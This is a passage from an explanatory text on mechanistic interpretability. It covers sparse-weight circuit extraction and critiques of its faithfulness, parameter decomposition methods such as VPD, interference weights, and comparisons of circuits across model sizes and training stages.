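Using averages over general text also gives more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. To test whether each circuit was necessary, Gao and colleagues removed it from the full model, which severely damaged performance on the task.

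### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it as five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel. The node count is higher because a query and its key count separately, as do reading from a channel and writing to it. The circuit works in four steps:

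1. The embedding of an opening quotation mark writes to one residual channel if the mark is single and to another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One feeds a third channel that detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other feeds a fourth that distinguishes the two kinds.
3. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 uses the detector channel as its key and the type channel as its value. It therefore skips the text in between, attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
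4. The head writes the type to a fifth channel, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The output weights turn this into the matching closing mark.

The head's query hardly varies, so the description treats it as a constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value in the full model across all the training text, the loss rose by only 0.000026 nats per token. They also found that, on ordinary code, the fifth channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, although they chose this example for its clarity.

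### Counting brackets

A harder task is deciding whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to a residual channel, where its size represents the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses this depth to choose between the endings. This simplified description has six channels, with 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges.

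Averaging is an unreliable way to count, so we can predict specific mistakes. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds 0.07.

| Tokens so far | Flat list, one open bracket | Nested list, two open brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

At 40 tokens, the nested list falls below the threshold, so the model should wrongly close only one bracket. The full model made this mistake on long nested lists, and the error tracked the activation of the depth channel. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. When Gao and colleagues put an unmatched opening bracket in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed two brackets instead of one.

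These predictions are stronger evidence than a good score for the isolated circuit, because they are about how the intact model behaves on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

The set-or-string circuit is only partly understood. In a version of the task where the variable is always called `current`, a head in layer 4 copies the name to the token that gives the variable its first value. A head in layer 6 matches the name and copies the type from that token. As with induction heads, one head labels a position and a later head finds it by that label. The circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges.

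### Smaller circuits at a price

Sparse models needed roughly one-sixteenth as many edges in their circuits as dense models that predicted text equally well. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved this trade-off. Training on more text generally did not, because it improved the predictions but made the circuits larger.

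Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits this simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as an open problem in November 2026.

The sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built for dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply such blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. The faster units don't work efficiently on scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect to train leading models this way. They hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

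### Bridges to dense models

Another way around the cost is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, which are maps between the two models' residual streams at each layer. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse streams at layer $i$, an encoder $f_i$ and a decoder $g_i$ should satisfy

$$f_i(h_i^d) \approx h_i^s, \qquad g_i(h_i^s) \approx h_i^d$$

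Training also penalises differences between the dense model's output and the output of a run that switches models partway. For example, the dense model processes the text up to layer 3, the bridge translates its stream, and the sparse model finishes. The same penalty applies to switches from the sparse model to the dense one.

The researchers tried this on a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. In the sparse model, they moved a channel that represents the type of quotation mark from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value. Translating this change into the dense model sharply raised its probability of a single quotation mark. In a second test, they used a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which needs a new line. The dense model's probability of a colon rose less steeply.

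Both results suggest that the dense model represents these properties in a form the bridge can map to. They provide little evidence about whether the dense model computes them by the same steps as the sparse one, particularly because the bridges were trained to produce activations the dense model can use. Gao and colleagues present this part of the work as preliminary.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid training a second model by rewriting a pretrained model's weight matrices as products of sparse ones. The method also gives smaller circuits at equal fidelity.

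### A replication finds circuits the model does not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple children's stories. The tasks were matching "he" or "she" to a name, a variant of the Mary-and-John task, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is rough.

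Drori then tested whether the circuits reflected the models they came from, beginning with a nonsense task. After a sentence like "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The task was harder than the ordinary pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. But a method that only uncovers existing behaviour shouldn't have solved the nonsense task at all.

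The circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the models. In one pronoun circuit, the only attention head attended equally to every token, whereas in the full model it attended mainly to the name. This still worked because the circuit kept only value channels that respond to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Another activated negatively on female names in the circuit and positively on male names in the full model.

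The most informative test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning prompts always had different genders, so two rules gave the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed only the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

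Drori replaced excluded nodes with zeros, rather than with averages as in the original method, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun.

### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing nodes shrinks the stream and therefore the divisor, so whatever remains has a larger effect.

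Suppose the full model writes 10 units in the direction that favours the right answer, into a stream of size 100. Normalisation divides by the stream's size, so the normalised signal is 0.1. If a circuit keeps only 1 of those units but the stream's size falls to 2, the normalised signal is 0.5, five times as strong as in the full model. With the original divisor of 100, it would be 0.01.

When Drori fixed the divisors at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisors closes the loophole but doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. On the same-gender sentences, circuits from a model 3,072 dimensions wide generalised better with fixed divisors, while those from a model 1,024 dimensions wide generalised worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so chance may have contributed to this difference.

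### Random and adversarial ablations

The effects of excluded nodes can also cancel. Suppose one node adds 2 logits to the model's preference for the right answer, and two excluded nodes contribute +3 and −3. Ablating both excluded nodes leaves the preference at 2, so they look irrelevant, but ablating only the +3 node reverses the preference to −1. Because of such cancellations, a search that always ablates every excluded node can produce almost any required result.

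A comment on Drori's post proposes ablating only some of the excluded nodes, chosen either at random or by an adversary to maximize the circuit's loss. The adversary must choose the same nodes for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small dense language model into simple components and searched for those that make it continue "The princess lost" with "her". Six components were enough when the search ablated all the others.

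| | Components | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | all | 0.586 |
| Small circuit, everything else ablated | 6 | 0.895 |
| Small circuit, adversarial ablation | 6 | below 0.0005 |

A search with random ablations found 14 components, which failed the adversarial test just as badly. When the search included an adversary, the circuit grew to 150 components. The six components promote "her", but they don't suppress the other words that the rest of the model would predict. Random ablation may therefore be too weak a remedy, and adversarial ablation can make circuits much harder to read. Bushnaq and colleagues also use adversarial ablation to train the components themselves.

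### What the critique means for sparse training

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that sparse training is a mistake. A bad extraction method can return a misleading circuit even from a model whose real circuits are simple. Some of Gao and colleagues' evidence, notably the bracket mistakes they produced in the full model, also doesn't depend on the isolated circuits. But their figure of 16 does depend on pruning, and the loophole could affect dense and sparse models to different degrees. Drori suggests developing a more faithful pruning method and then repeating the comparison.

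Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that ablating with averages is an imperfect test and that their circuits fail the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. That standard requires the model's behavior to be preserved when excluded nodes take values from other inputs, and when nodes in the circuit take values from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Their paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, after Drori's critique, with the same abstract as in November 2025, including the statement that the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor".

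Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied some of the lessons to vision transformers, which classify images. After ordinary training, Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the rest. Each circuit had to reproduce its model's decisions, including mistakes, and no normalisation step could divide by a smaller number than it did in the full model. Zhang compared circuits only at equal fidelity. On average, circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the sparse models. The sparse models' circuits had far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout those models.

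Without the limit on normalisation, the dense model's circuits lost more fidelity than those of the sparsest models, which would have made the sparse circuits look smaller. This is a reason to check the comparison in language models too. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights lets a network organise its computation around them, whereas removing weights afterwards leaves the old organisation in place. Testing this would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

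### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse training by asking whether a short description could identify where in ordinary text a single weight matters. They did this without extracting circuits.

They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured the loss $CE_f$. If $CE_0$ is the normal loss and $\Delta CE$ is the increase from removing the weight everywhere, then

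$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta CE}$$

They also calculated recovery with the weight present only where the rule did not apply, and called this the inverse. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions.

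They ran the test on a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M. The strictest version required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Share of nonzero weights that passed | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
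| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results on one new sample. The later paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The strictest results are the safest to rely on. They still favour sparse training, and Drori's objections don't apply to them because no pruning was involved.

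Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Among weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter passed the strictest test. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

A successful rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron responds mainly to numbers, and its nine input weights have different rules, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. The rules depend only on nearby tokens and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string", which the quote-closing circuit has to track. Some weights that failed the test may therefore have a simple role that the test couldn't describe.

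## Splitting the weights of an ordinary language model into parts

Individual weights are a poor unit of analysis in an ordinary dense model. In Pythia-70M, only 0.4% of them passed the strictest version of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test. To get better units, parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. These parts add up to the model's own weights, unlike a transcoder, which replaces an MLP layer with a different network.

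### Rank-one parts

The simplest kind of matrix has rank one and can be written $u v^\top$. It reads its input along a single direction $v$ and writes along a single direction $u$. With $v = (1, -1)$ and $u = (2, 0)$, for example, the input $(3, 1)$ gives a reading of $3 - 1 = 2$, and the part writes $(4, 0)$. Parameter decomposition approximates each weight matrix by a sum of such parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

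There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that are in superposition.

Any matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. To choose among them, Bushnaq and colleagues require that any combination of the parts that don't matter on an input can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Removing them all at once is a much weaker test, because the removed parts can cancel each other out, just as excluded nodes can. For example, someone could split a single weight of 2 into parts of 2, 2 and −2 and claim that only the first part matters. Removing the other two together leaves the weight at 2, but removing just one of them changes it to 0 or 4.

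The same trick works on a large scale. One could create a separate part for every training example that reproduces the model's output on that example, then add one big leftover part so that all the parts sum to the model's weights. This decomposition would pass the weak test perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works.

Explanations that pass the strict test can also be combined. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set for a second, the two sets together should work for both, because adding parts that an input doesn't need does no harm.

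### From attribution to an adversary

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced in 2025, set the basic aims: the parts should sum to the original weights, each part should be simple, and only a few should be needed for any given input. It used attribution scores to decide which parts mattered. A part could span the whole network, and storing such a part took as much memory as storing the network.

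Stochastic parameter decomposition, from the same year, restricts each part to a rank-one piece of one matrix. According to Shi and colleagues, this version costs less and is less sensitive to its settings. It replaces attribution with a second network, trained to predict an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every part at every token position. Training then multiplies each part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

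where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the output close to the original model's.

Random ablations can miss the combinations of ablated parts that harm the output most. In the example above, the average remaining weight under random ablation is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, which is correct. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random ablations only, they could still find combinations that made the model's output worse than random guessing.

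Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary that adjusts the values of $r_c$ to do as much damage as possible. It also penalises parts that are used often, because a single rank-one part can otherwise take on two unrelated jobs that rarely occur together. If a part matters at $n_c$ positions, the penalty is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c)$$

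The penalty is 4,484 for one part that matters at 500 positions and 3,986 in total for two parts that each matter at 250 positions, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

### A four-layer model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights, but not its embeddings. The trained decomposition used only about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts. An average of 205 parts mattered at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

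To judge how well the parts reproduce the model, the researchers measured the parts' loss on new text and looked up when in training the model had reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

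The last column shows how much small differences in loss can matter. With only its important parts, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training.

The decomposition becomes less reliable as an adversarial search runs longer. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so a long enough search can make the model confidently wrong by removing only parts that supposedly don't matter.

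The network that predicts each part's importance is also large. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The parts are simple, but the rule for when each one matters is inside this network, which nobody has interpreted.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's MLP parts with transcoders trained on the same model. Under each method's standard training, VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active units, for all three ways of counting units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. When both trained on the final output, VPD lost this advantage, raising the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats, compared with 0.18 for the best transcoders.

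However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained with clean inputs at every layer, and these raised the loss by about 3 nats when each layer instead received the errors of the replacements before it. VPD's results hardly changed. A transcoder trained on the final output can apparently learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors rather than learning what each MLP does.

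VPD also avoided a common problem with learned features, which tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. When the number of available parts increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The parts are less reproducible, though. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions, where 1 means identical. Transcoders with standard training scored up to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, much as Chen and colleagues found many circuits for one task.

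### Attention patterns shared by several heads

Circuit studies usually treat an attention head as one unit, but a part of a query or key matrix can extend over every head in its layer. The attention score from position $t$ to position $s$ in head $h$ then splits into one term for each pair of query and key parts:

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} \left(v_c^\top x_t\right)\left(u_c^{h\top} R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}^{h}\right)\left(v_{c'}^\top x_s\right)$$

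Here $c$ runs over query parts and $c'$ over key parts, $u_c^h$ is the section of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Kamath and colleagues split attention scores in a similar way, but into pairs of learned features.

In the model's second layer, VPD found one query part and one key part that together favour recent positions in most of the layer's heads. Each part is important on over 96% of tokens. A conventional analysis would instead call one of the layer's heads a previous-token head, because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query parts made little difference. The heads seem to differ in most of the information they read from those tokens, though the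 evidence is weak.

The same query part also pairs with a second key part, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at short range in some heads and long range in others. A more selective query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with a key part for the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", but they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

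### Circuits for a pronoun and a bracket

The pronoun circuit from the previous section, which continues "The princess lost" with "her", is made of these parts and has two main pathways. In one, MLP parts in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the next position. The query and key parts involved are active on almost every token, so this is ordinary previous-token attention rather than attention specific to people. In the other pathway, MLP parts in the third layer detect that "lost" is a verb and promote pronouns that could follow it. Removing the attention part that writes the female signal changed the full model's answer to "his".

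For "The prince lost", the search found 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 in the princess circuit. It also found a six-part circuit that works only when everything else is removed. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence through those six parts, they predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun. The 150-part circuit is incomplete. Under adversarial ablation, it gives "her" a probability of 0.443, compared with 0.586 in the full model, and the researchers did not try to explain most of its parts.

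A second circuit, with 158 parts, closes an angle bracket. After `<u, v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. Two MLP parts favour this particular bracket:

| Removed from the full model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| MLP part in the last layer | 0.158 |
| MLP part in the third layer | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

When they are missing, much of the probability moves to other closing marks, so the model still detects that a mark is open but not which kind. Attention in the second and third layers supplies that detail. Information that arrives in the second layer helps trigger a third-layer query for an opening mark.

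This circuit also shows how an ordinary ablation test can mislead. Removing the second layer's attention outputs from the full model at the position where it answers reduced the probability of `>` to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit, with all the unimportant parts switched off, left the probability near 1. The circuit failed like the full model only with adversarial ablation, which gave `>` a probability of 0.021.

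The edges in these graphs come from gradients, which can underestimate an influence that passes through a head whose attention is already close to 0% or 100%. Each edge shows how strongly one part affected another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't consider the graphs a full account of the computation.

### Editing one part by hand

If a part has one clear function, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose an MLP part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

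They compared this manual edit with low-rank adapters, small additions to the same matrix trained on examples of the desired behaviour. Adapters trained on 10 examples changed the surrounding text less than the edit did but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, the adapters disturbed both less than the edit did. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, because the model has several parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit shows that a part's description can be good enough to guide a change to the model.

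### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to withstand stronger adversaries, but they doubt that it should withstand every one. Suppose 100 idle parts each add noise to a logit, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise cancels, so it would be reasonable to call all 100 unimportant. But an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the logit by 5. Making the adversary use the same choices across many inputs limits this problem, but how much robustness is enough is still an open question.

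Size is another limit. Shi and colleagues say the largest demonstrations involved about 100 million weights, 10 to 1,000 times fewer than in the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have published feature dictionaries.

### An outside test and a sparser alternative

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* tested VPD on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. The standard version improved slowly and levelled off before it matched the model's predictions closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. A version trained to reproduce the matrix's output did match them, but its circuits needed more connections than those from the paper's own method. The test covered only one matrix and was run by researchers with a rival method, so it is weak evidence of how VPD would perform on all of GPT-2.

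Their method, sparse weight decomposition, also produces rank-one parts, but each one reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. It chooses the sparse factors $A$ and $B$ to minimise the error on typical activations $h$ under a fixed budget of $K$ nonzero entries:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K$$

This took a few thousand tokens of text, compared with about a million for the methods that train a replacement. The circuits had fewer connections on all four tasks tested in GPT-2 small. Counting connections favours sparse parts by design, because the matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a single part with dense read and write directions already counts as 3,840 connections. Counting parts is a fairer comparison, and the paper also reports circuits with fewer parts.

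Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90 at first and 3.44 after they fine-tuned the nonzero values. A model trained from the start with equally sparse weights reached 3.45 but used over 100 times as much text. Removing circuits from the two models had similar effects on two tasks. On two other tasks, the Mary-and-John task and a documentation task, removing the circuits from the model trained with sparse weights had almost no effect or helped, while the rewritten GPT-2 depended on its circuits.

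The method takes little enough compute to be applied to a matrix in a model with 27 billion weights. But its circuit tests ablate all the excluded parts at once, which is the weaker kind of test.

### Interference weights

Even with good units, the connections between them can be misleading, because directions in superposition overlap. In the pentagon of features that Elhage, Hume and colleagues found, for example, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so an output that reads one feature also receives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ of each neighbour, whether or not that connection is useful.

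In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer at Anthropic. They described its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the model's matrices to get a separate weight for every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This expanded the model's 2.9 million weights to about 331 million. With the transcoder's error term included, the expanded version gives exactly the same output as the original model.

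Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as a connection that either has no relevant effect or does harm. For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse there.

They measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a token with probability $p$, this is

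$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p(1-p)\big]$$

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the token it promotes is very unlikely. If the source is active with $s = 1$, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.32, while a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores only 0.0008.

A weight's size was an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were useful, but those of a feature for French word endings promoted Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide, as the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, although those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

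### Why removing interference leaves a dense model

If most connections were interference, deleting them might leave a small set of rules that describes the model on every input. Turner and colleagues tried this by removing the least effective weights first.

| Share removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

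The model tolerates a lot of pruning, but 50 million weights is still 17 times as many as the original model had. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about the original number, badly hurt its performance.

A better way of ranking the weights would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Tens of percent had a statistically clear benefit, which amounts to tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model. Most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate doesn't account for how removing many at once might change their effects.

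They suspect that the units are the problem. Suppose 500 upper-case tokens each make 500 others more likely. Direct connections would take 250,000 weights, all of them helpful, but an intermediate unit for "upper case" would reduce this to 1,000. So a model that is dense when described token by token can be sparse when described in broader categories, just as modular multiplication looked dense until Nguyen reordered the numbers.

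The pruning results are also averages over ordinary text. An average rise of 0.01 nats could come from a tiny change everywhere or a rise of 1 nat on 1% of tokens, so a low average doesn't show that the remaining weights describe the model on rare inputs. An attribution graph avoids much of the interference, but only because it covers a single prompt.

VPD's parts are another possible set of units, and their resistance to ablation is meant to let explanations of single prompts combine into a general one. However, Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in the connections between these parts, because those connections also pass through the residual stream. The 10,000 parts of the four-layer model form nearly 50 million pairs. Many pairs can't interact directly, but neither study measures how many of the remaining connections the model needs.

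## Comparing circuits across model sizes and training stages

Researchers have found most circuits in small models, where searching takes less computation. Whether a finding carries over to a larger model, or to the same model after more training, depends on which kind of similarity is meant. Two circuits can follow the same algorithm (the same steps in the same order), use the same components, such as particular attention heads, or be the same size. One kind of similarity doesn't imply the others. For example, the Mary-and-John circuits in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use a similar algorithm, although the two models have no heads in common. Two circuits can share a head only if they come from the same model, perhaps at different stages of training.

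### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. They gave it multiple-choice exam questions from six subjects in which it does well, and it had to reply with the letter of the right answer, A to D. They examined how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it identifies the right answer.

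Smaller versions of the model can't do this. Guessing would give 25%:

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Even when the question only asked which option matched a given word, the two smaller models did no better than chance. They spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one. The smaller models therefore have no circuit for this task to compare with Chinchilla's.

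Lieberum and colleagues ranked heads and MLP layers by how much each directly raises the logit of the correct answer's letter. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model usually gave the first question's answer.

The heads fall into four loose groups. Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer, single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, and uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters. Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and probably strengthen information that is already there.

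Each letter comes before its answer, so the model's activations at "B" can't include information about the text of answer B. Other heads, called content gatherers, therefore attend from the end of the prompt to the last words of the right answer. Their output adds information about which answer is right to the queries of the correct-letter heads. The keys at the four letters identify the labels, so the query matches the key at the right answer's letter, and the correct-letter head copies that letter to the output.

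Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the averages from these queries and keys, and could then compress them to three dimensions per head without hurting performance on the exam questions. One would expect three dimensions for four labels, since four points centred on their average never need more. The researchers guessed that the dimensions encode an item's place in a list, and tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing line breaks with semicolons made no real difference. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads contributed almost nothing.

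The heads therefore seem to represent partly a position in a list and partly the letters A to D. Other results remain unexplained, such as why copying in almost any one of the 45 nodes lowered B's logit when B was the right answer. The study shows that existing methods can find important nodes in a model of this size, but its account of what those nodes represent holds only for a narrow kind of prompt.

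Other large models may answer multiple-choice questions differently. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found "correct answer" features in the keys, whereas the keys of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads did not by themselves indicate which answer was right. The two models may use different algorithms, but the studies also analyzed different units, which could account for the difference.

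### The same algorithm with different heads

A direct comparison needs a task that models of several sizes can do. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The Pythia models share their training data and have 154 published checkpoints each. The tasks were Mary-and-John, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

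All but the smallest models learned each task after roughly the same amount of text. But on the Mary-and-John task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance.

The heads then kept changing. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task stayed stable.

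To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure three steps of the Mary-and-John circuit at many checkpoints. For each step they calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of all heads that could act at that step}}$$

For the first step, they measured the share of the effect on the output that came from name movers and copy-suppression heads. For the next two, they measured the share of the effect on the name movers that came from S-inhibition heads, and the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that came from induction and duplicate-token heads. Once the circuit had formed, these shares hardly changed. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, they were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step.

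This is good evidence that the roles persist, because the researchers identified the heads afresh at each checkpoint. The test is coarse, though, because the last of the three measurements counts any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score as having the expected role. The algorithm also varies somewhat between models. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and copy-suppression heads help the Pythia models choose the right name but hinder GPT-2 small. All the models tested came from one family, and more complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

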